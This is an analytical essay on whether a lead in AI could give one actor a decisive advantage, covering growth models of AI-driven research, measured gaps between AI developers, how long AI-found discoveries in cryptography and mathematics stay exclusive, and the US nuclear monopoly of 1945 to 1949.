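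Let *A* be the AI's capability. Many models assume that *A* increases at a speed proportional to *A* raised to some power *r*. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the leader's percentage lead over the rival stays constant. If *r* is above 1, the percentage lead grows, and if *r* is below 1, it shrinks. In all three cases, the rival reaches each level of capability the same number of months after the leader, provided that both developers follow the same equation with the same resources.

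Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and his colleagues have a model that shows what determines *r*. As Ord describes it, AI can already do research as well as a person, and *A* measures how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work, and a number λ of at most 1 represents this loss. Ideas also become harder to find, which a second number, β, represents. The result is

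*r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. A leader with a 12% higher *A* would have a growth rate only 2.3% higher than its rival's. Feedback from slightly better AI favours the leader, but very weakly at first.

More computing power makes a larger difference. In the same model, progress is also proportional to computing power raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.7, a leader with twice as many chips advances about 1.6 times as fast as a rival at the same level. If the two start level, the rival needs about 16 months to get as far as the leader gets in ten, so it reaches that point six months later, and the leader's lead in clock time keeps growing. An actor that wants to increase its lead therefore gains more from buying chips than from being a month ahead in ideas, though rivals can see large chip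 purchases more easily than ideas.

The most extreme form of feedback would let capability rise without limit by a fixed date. In a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years. They run the AI researchers who design the next generation, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of the fourth year. A rival six months behind the leader would be one doubling behind after three and a half years. About five months later, it would be four doublings behind, with one-sixteenth of the leader's speed.

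Ord argues that real AI research is very unlikely to behave like this. Progress comes in rounds, in which people or AIs design a system, build it and use it to design the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Capability can rise without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A round may take seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for the main training of a new model, and decades for a new method of making chips. He expects each kind of round to reach some minimum length.

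Ord finds it plausible that growth accelerates as AI takes over the research, becomes a fast exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off near a ceiling. If capability doubles every six months, a rival one month behind has 89% of the leader's capability. If research became ten times faster, so that capability doubled about every 18 days, the same rival would have only about 32%. The rival reaches the ceiling a month after the leader and the gap disappears, unless the rival's methods have a lower ceiling, which Ord leaves open. On this account the leader's advantage is temporary and is greatest in the middle of the process, though it might be enough at that point if the leader acted in time.

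### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best evidence on the present pace comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

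The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, about two years of earlier progress takes one year. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

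METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers confidently rule out a quicker build-up of training compute as the cause, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less.

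Kwa, who works at METR, has examined why a large increase in researchers' code output may bring a smaller increase in research. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double their output. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it measures how fast the models improve rather than how much code the company writes.

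Public models show less acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best public scores on its index have risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden step and otherwise no change of pace. He says this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, some of the acceleration has occurred in models that rivals cannot see.

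How this help from AI affects the leader's head start depends partly on whether rivals get it too. Anthropic sells access to its models, so a rival that uses them for its own research gets some of the same help. But only Anthropic can use its newest internal models until it releases them. METR's figures do not separate shared help from private help.

### How far behind the rivals are

If rivals had continued at the old pace since October 2025 while Anthropic advanced at twice that pace, they would have fallen about another year behind. The gaps between public models have not grown nearly that much.

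Most estimates of the lag take the trailing group's latest model and count back to when the leading group first had an equal score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this for open-weight models, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) uses Epoch's index, and Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages 18 benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity skills.

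| Trailing group | Leading group | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Best public closed model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model, same date | Best public closed model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Closed models | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models, 18 benchmarks | Closed models | just under 5 months | Dborin |
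| Open-weight models, length of tasks | Closed models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | Closed models | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Chinese models since 2023 | US models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models' lag has shown no clear trend. Edwards and Emberson's figure of four months is slightly higher than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. Raschka's figures for earlier releases are 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lag also rises and falls with the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

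Forecasts from such data have a poor record. Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026, but doubted the result because the average over all 18 benchmarks was flat. On that date, Raschka measured the gap of 93 days on another index from the same firm. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

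A roughly constant lag during a period of faster progress fits the case in which everyone hoards ideas better than the one in which 90% of ideas are public. In the second case, doubling everyone's pace should have cut a three-month lead to about six weeks. But this is weak evidence. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier rate, as METR found with all developers included, the lead should have fallen to about nine weeks, and that drop would be hard to notice when lags vary this much between releases and indices. A constant lag could also mean that followers copy each new model and take about the same time to do so each time.

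A gap in percentage points is less informative than a gap in time, because its size depends on the scale used. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best US model leads the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, which sounds much closer than Epoch's seven months. Ord points out that the same progress in computer chess is linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of winning. A lead in time is the same on either scale, because it depends only on when each side reached the same point.

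The gap was much larger in cyberattack ability. In July 2026 a joint UK and US study tested Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model, on cyberattacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. A lead this large might matter for premise 3, although a lead in one hacking test is far from a decisive invention.

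Today's general leads are too short by Kokotajlo's own measure. For a four-month lead to equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, technology would have to advance 90 times as fast as it did then. For a seven-month lead, it would have to advance about 51 times as fast. METR found that the speed of progress in one field had doubled compared with that field's own recent past.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

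Private models could make the real gaps larger than these. If one company tests a model internally for three months before release and a rival releases its models at once, the rival could seem three months behind but really be six. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do. The companies could therefore get more research out of a model even after everyone has access to it.

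A developer's methods are harder to count than its models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has an idea lead, meaning that it knows useful things its competitors do not. Outsiders cannot tell whether competitors have already found the same things, or how many weeks of work those things would save them.

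Developers of open-weight models also hoard ideas. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full recipe for the training data. A rival can download and use such a model, but must work out for itself how to make the next one. The public share of new ideas in AI is therefore probably well below the 90% of Kokotajlo's second case, though nobody has measured it.

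Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would help outsiders judge whether a lead was about to become more valuable. But they would cover only a limited period, and Ord shows that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

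## How long one actor can keep an invention to itself

Under premise 4, the leader keeps its invention to itself long enough to build and use it. A general lead in AI does not guarantee this. A rival four months behind might steal an invention within a week, or look for it for years without success.

The exclusive period is the time during which only one actor has a given invention. It ends as soon as a rival rediscovers the invention independently, steals it, or learns to imitate it by studying how the leader uses it. Because any one of these is enough, the period can be short even if each would probably take a long time on its own.

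### Five rivals and one secret

Suppose five rivals are looking for the same invention, success depends largely on luck, and each would need 30 months on average. In any month each has about a one-in-30 chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in six. The first rediscovery therefore comes after about six months on average. Half the time it comes within about four months, and the leader has only a 14% chance of still having the invention to itself after a year.

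| Threats to the secret | Average exclusive period |
|---|---|
| One rival who needs 30 months on average | 30 months |
| Two such rivals | 15 months |
| Five such rivals | 6 months |
| Five such rivals, and spies who need 12 months on average | 4 months |
| The same rivals and spies, and imitators who need 12 months on average | 3 months |

These figures assume that each rival's chance of finding the invention is independent of the others'. If the five rivals use models trained on similar data, they may behave more like a single rival, which would let the leader keep the invention to itself for longer. That would not happen if the leader's model were so similar to theirs that they found the invention soon after the leader did.

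Rivals also search faster once they learn that an invention is possible. Suppose a rival divides its effort equally among ten projects, nine of which can never work. If it hears that someone has succeeded at the tenth, it can move everybody to that project, which cuts the time it needs from 30 months to three. With five rivals in this position, the first succeeds after about 18 days.

AI research in mathematics illustrates how much a rival can gain just from learning which problems have been solved. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, and that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it attempted. A rival with an equally good model who saw only the list of solved problems, not the proofs, could skip more than 90% of those attempts.

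An actor that uses an invention openly usually reveals that the invention is possible. A new weapon that destroys a target shows everyone that such a weapon can exist. A code-breaker can hide its success for longer if it does not act too obviously on what it reads.

### A hypothesis refuted twice in ten days

Later that October, two companies made nearly the same discovery about 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The problem is to determine whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* attempts, so each additional variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.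 A clever method might multiply the work by less than two for each extra variable, but no method could reduce that factor below some fixed number above one.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI's algorithm disproves the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slower than *n*, so the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the running time eventually falls towards one.

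OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic therefore had the result alone for at most ten days, and probably less, since OpenAI's model must have found its proof before the announcement. By 28 October, according to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described an even simpler refutation.

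Two discoveries this close together would be surprising if each company's search were slow and its success largely a matter of chance. If OpenAI had needed 30 months on average from the day of Anthropic's discovery, it would have had about a 1% chance of succeeding within ten days. The timing fits better with two models of similar ability reaching the same threshold. But this is one striking case, and companies that each work through hundreds of problems will sometimes solve the same one at nearly the same time by luck.

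The discovery was also cheap to repeat. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to find the algorithm. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $700, not counting failed attempts.

Keeping OpenAI's algorithm secret would have had almost no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm starts to improve on trying every combination only at 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it tries every combination. A company that had hidden the algorithm could have got a head start on further theorems, but could not have used it to break a code.

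### Two factoring records in sixteen days

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the public record for factoring such numbers was broken twice in September. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used its agent Devin to factor an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number on 19 September.

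Neither company needed a secret idea. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and used otherwise idle machines. Weis may well have started before Lu announced anything, so the 16 days don't measure how long it takes to copy a rival, but they do show that two companies could exploit the same neglected opportunity at almost the same time. The centrifuge offered a similarly cheap improvement in the 1940s, but this time nobody had it to themselves for long.

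Secrecy could have been useful here. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs, so someone who had kept quiet might have attacked the old systems that still use them. But standards bodies have discouraged such keys for more than a decade, and the 2,048-bit keys that have largely replaced them take about four billion times as much work to break, by standard estimates of key strength.

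### An attack on encryption that is still being introduced

A large quantum computer could break RSA and the other main public-key methods in use today, so governments and companies are moving to replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Many of these rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking the encryption amounts to finding a grid point very close to a given location. "Structured" lattices repeat a pattern, which makes them more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit.

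On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company used unreleased Claude models to find it. For certain structured lattices of size *n*, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*. This is far slower than cryptographers had expected, so making these lattices larger adds much less security than they had thought.

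The work poses no immediate danger. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it before publication, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the panel's conclusions. To break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two current US standards based on structured lattices, the attack would need vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were already infeasible. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

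CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, though perhaps not enough to threaten real systems. It advises organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine methods with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in its standards, but wants organisations to adopt them faster.

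Anthropic and OpenAI each chose when to disclose their results. Anthropic gave its results to the reviewers on 16 November, two weeks before everyone else got them. OpenAI held some of its October results for about as long, since the earliest manuscripts Fortnow links to are dated 23 September.

By publishing the attack, Anthropic gave up any head start it had towards a practical version, because any cryptographer can now try to improve it. Publication also helped the cipher's users, who can now choose larger keys or a different method before an attacker can do any harm. An attack on a cipher is most valuable while its users trust the cipher, so a code-breaking advantage can end without any rival getting the invention if the target stops using that cipher.

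### Discoveries that remain unpublished

Another set of discoveries is still secret. On 2 December the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural. Nobody has said publicly whether the companies found the same thing.

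Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

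Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the call for a faster transition. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

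Several actors in two countries already know the secret, so no single actor has it exclusively, although the group might still have an advantage over everyone else. Foreign laboratories also learned from the warning that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, though not where to look. Officials could hardly avoid revealing this, because nobody replaces working encryption without a reason.

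If any of these weaknesses can be exploited in practice, which no official has claimed, even a short exclusive period could be valuable. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so someone who could read them for only a few weeks might learn years of secrets. Replacing encryption is also slow. Britain wants to finish replacing it in its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and the US government has given its agencies until 2035.

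These undisclosed results are also a reason not to generalise from the published ones. Outsiders can tell how long a secret lasted only after it has ended, so the discoveries with known dates are mostly ones that rivals matched quickly or that the finder chose to publish. A company that hid something useful for a year would not appear in the record.

### Two older secrets in cryptography

Older cases are more informative about long secrets, because governments have declassified some of them. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical method. In 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, quickly found one, which was essentially RSA. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key while communicating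 in public. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years but had the method to itself for only about three and a half. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key encryption in 1976, together with a method like Williamson's. They had no complete system, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, RSA, within about a year of reading their paper. GCHQ had taken over three years to get from the idea to a method.

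GCHQ appears to have gained very little from inventing public-key cryptography. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and there is no public evidence that the agency made serious use of the method before academics rediscovered it. The method is also most useful when strangers adopt the same system, as they later did for online shopping and banking, so GCHQ gave up most of its value by keeping it secret.

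Methods of attack are better suited to secrecy. In 1974, designers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted version. One of them, Don Coppersmith, revealed in 1994 that IBM had kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own discovery of it in 1990, so for about 16 years the United States had a general way to attack ciphers that academic researchers didn't know about. No public record shows what the NSA read with it.

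That is long enough to satisfy premise 4, and it shows that mathematics does not always spread quickly. But few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, whereas several companies with similar AI now work on the same famous problems. Today, one actor could more plausibly keep an invention to itself for years in a field that most laboratories neglect.

### Why a proof is easier to lose than a weapon

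Anyone who copies the file containing a proof or a program has the whole invention. A computer can check a formal proof, so a thief does not have to trust its author. Someone who steals a weapon design still has to build the weapon, as the Soviet Union did after its spies obtained American bomb designs.

Suppose the leader needs *B* months to build a weapon, a rival needs *C* months, and the rival gets the design *T* months after the leader. If both start building at once, the leader is the only one with a working weapon for

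*T* + *C* − *B* months.

If a rival gets the design four months after the leader and both need two years to build the weapon, only the leader has it for four months. If the rival needs three years, only the leader has it for 16 months. If the rival needs only 18 months, it finishes two months before the leader. A long construction time therefore protects the leader only if its rivals build more slowly.

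For software, *B* and *C* may be close to zero. The leader gets only *T* months, but can use all of them.

Some of the 2026 discoveries need too much hardware to belong at the software end of this scale. Factoring large numbers takes many GPUs, and the lattice attack would need an enormous quantum computer. Even if a state had kept the lattice attack secret and somehow made it efficient, it would still have had to build the computer, which would have given rivals years to rediscover the mathematics or change their encryption.

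### What makes an exclusive period longer

A company can protect the discoveries it makes with a model by keeping the model unreleased, because rivals then cannot ask it the same question. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model behind the October proofs was still unreleased two weeks after they came out. Once a company sells access to its model, any customer can repeat a discovery that the model makes easily. To sell access and still keep a discovery secret, the company must stop the model from answering certain questions.

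Research inside a data centre is also hard for outsiders to observe. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a data centre's power use, but the images can't show whether its computers are designing drugs or breaking ciphers. Fewer people need to know the results, so fewer can leak them. The Manhattan Project needed enormous plants and a vast workforce, while Anthropic's model found its algorithm for 3-SAT without human input.

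Rivals may still notice when an actor publishes nothing on a subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb from the disappearance of their fission papers from journals. AI laboratories that publish hundreds of results in one field and none in a neighbouring one could reveal secret work in the same way. Keeping everything on computers also creates a new risk, because one hacker could steal every discovery at once, or steal the model and use it to make the next ones.

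If a discovery takes a great deal of computing power, rivals without that much can't repeat it. Anyone could afford the $700 in the earlier illustration. A discovery that took 100,000 times as many tokens would cost $70 million at the same price per token, and only large companies and governments could repeat it. Pruet and colleagues list unknowns that determine how fast capabilities spread, including how much computing power it takes to reach important thresholds. A scarce material can also keep rivals out, as enriched uranium did in 1945.

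Governments can restrict research or publication. Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the rules could give the agency a first look at findings and that, also according to Reuters, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The NSA objects to accounts that it had asked the companies to pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

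Such rules would change who holds a secret as well as how long it lasts. If the state sees each discovery first, it may gain the advantage even though a company's AI did the work. In the example with five rivals, a ban that stopped the three domestic ones would lengthen the average exclusive period from six to 15 months. It would not affect the two abroad, and Constantin's headline quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A pause that also stopped the leader would give foreign laboratories time to make the discovery first, and would leave domestic companies less able to find weaknesses in their own systems before others do.

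## What the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. No other state in modern times has been the only one to have a weapon so far beyond its rivals' best for so long. Those four years are the closest thing to a historical test of premise 5, that an invention can be enough to dominate rivals whatever weapons and allies they have. The United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. Whether it could have is harder to answer, and depends first on how many bombs it had.

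### A very small stockpile

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Combined yield in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 million |
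| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 million |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 million |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers, including 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The department's figures are more reliable because they come from the government's own records.

The Allies dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe during the Second World War. The American nuclear stockpile of 1947 had roughly a tenth of that explosive power. Those weapons could have done their damage in days instead of years, but Germany had absorbed far more and fought on until Allied armies occupied it.

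Nuclear weapons production nearly stopped after the war. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes General Groves struggling to hold together what remained of the Manhattan Project, while technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford site, which made the plutonium. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to someone in the room. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but they had only 13 and too few trained teams to assemble even those.

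Assembly and delivery were also bottlenecks. Assembling one bomb took 39 men more than two days. Through 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry one, and they needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as planned.

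Almost nobody knew how weak this force was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his remarks. In principle such secrecy helps a monopolist, because a rival may think the arsenal is larger than it is. But a Soviet spy had passed on American production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium, so Stalin may have had a better idea of the arsenal's size than McMahon did.

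### What 70 ruined cities would have achieved

In May 1949 a committee of American officers produced the first systematic estimate of what an atomic offensive would do. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days.

They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed.

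The committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. It expected most Soviet citizens to see the attack as proof that their government's propaganda was true, and to become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would slow it later.

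In reaching these conclusions, the officers assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because other staff were studying the chances of delivery separately. The Dayton exercise had given reason to doubt that assumption. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, thought the officers had underestimated the effects of the bombing. They accepted the industrial estimate but thought that so much destruction in so short a time would considerably delay recovery, and they treated the psychological findings as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle.

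The Soviet Union's recent history supports the committee on that question. The country had not surrendered to Germany despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the deaths the committee predicted. But the committee still called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending", because nothing else could do such damage so quickly and the bomb would make the work of other forces much easier. By this estimate, the United States in 1949 had a major advantage in a long war but not a decisive strategic advantage.

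### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet intelligence had the design of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave a courier a detailed description in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied more information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one.

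The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months. Secrecy did not prolong it, because the Soviet Union had the bomb's design from the start. The Soviets needed that time to build the mines, reactors and chemical plants that the Americans had already built.

Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. One reason to think it saved no more than two is that Soviet physicists were also developing their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful. They tested it successfully in September 1951. Copying a bomb known to work was the safer choice for scientists who answered to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former chief of secret police.

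The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which spying could not supply. According to Ord, most of the powers found uranium fairly easily, but the shortage seriously constrained the Soviet Union, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops then found uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, said that this brought forward the start of its first plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, the captured uranium saved about as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimates.

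The rest came from new mines, many of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the whole Soviet project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. That total was roughly three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. An embargo on ore could not have lasted forever, because low-grade uranium is too common for anyone to control.

American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves spoke of up to 20 years. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. A leader that plans around how long it expects to be the only one with an invention can easily be wrong by four years.

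### What the monopoly did and did not obtain

The monopoly's one clear success came in its first month. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Truman warned Japan to expect more such attacks, and Japan announced its surrender within nine days. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counts this as a nuclear threat that worked, but cautions that the threat may not have been the only reason. Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union had entered the war against it on 8 August.

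The United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union with its nuclear monopoly. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded very little. Over the next three years communists took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

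In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that all countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons before the controls were set up. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. It refused, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

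The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blocking the roads and railways into West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but none of those he sent could carry one. The United States had 50 atomic bombs at the time, fewer than the number of urban areas on the target list that the Harmon committee later assessed. American and British aircraft supplied West Berlin for nearly a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

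Soviet forces harassed the Berlin airlift but did not try to shoot down its planes, and fear of war with a nuclear power is one plausible reason. Some people also credit the monopoly with keeping the Soviet army out of western Europe. This is hard to assess, because there is little sign that Stalin wanted another major war so soon after the last one.

### Why there was no preventive war

A few people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country that wasn't a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy any attempt early on. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for several years after the war that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. He hoped the threat alone would be enough.

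The United States could not have carried out such a policy with any confidence. Until 1948 it had too few bombs, aircraft and assembly teams for a decisive attack. Soviet forces had no way to bomb American cities, but they could have responded by overrunning America's allies in western Europe. The United States could not have stopped them, because it had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million two years later.

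Unwillingness to use the bomb also limited what the United States could gain from it. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He kept the weapons in civilian hands although the armed forces asked for them. When Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in 1950 that the country might start a war to secure peace, the administration disowned the speech. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

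NSC-68, a policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, gave both military and moral arguments against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It said an attack was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its forces from dominating most of Europe and Asia, and it also called such an attack morally repugnant. The paper doesn't show whether the moral objection would have held without the military one.

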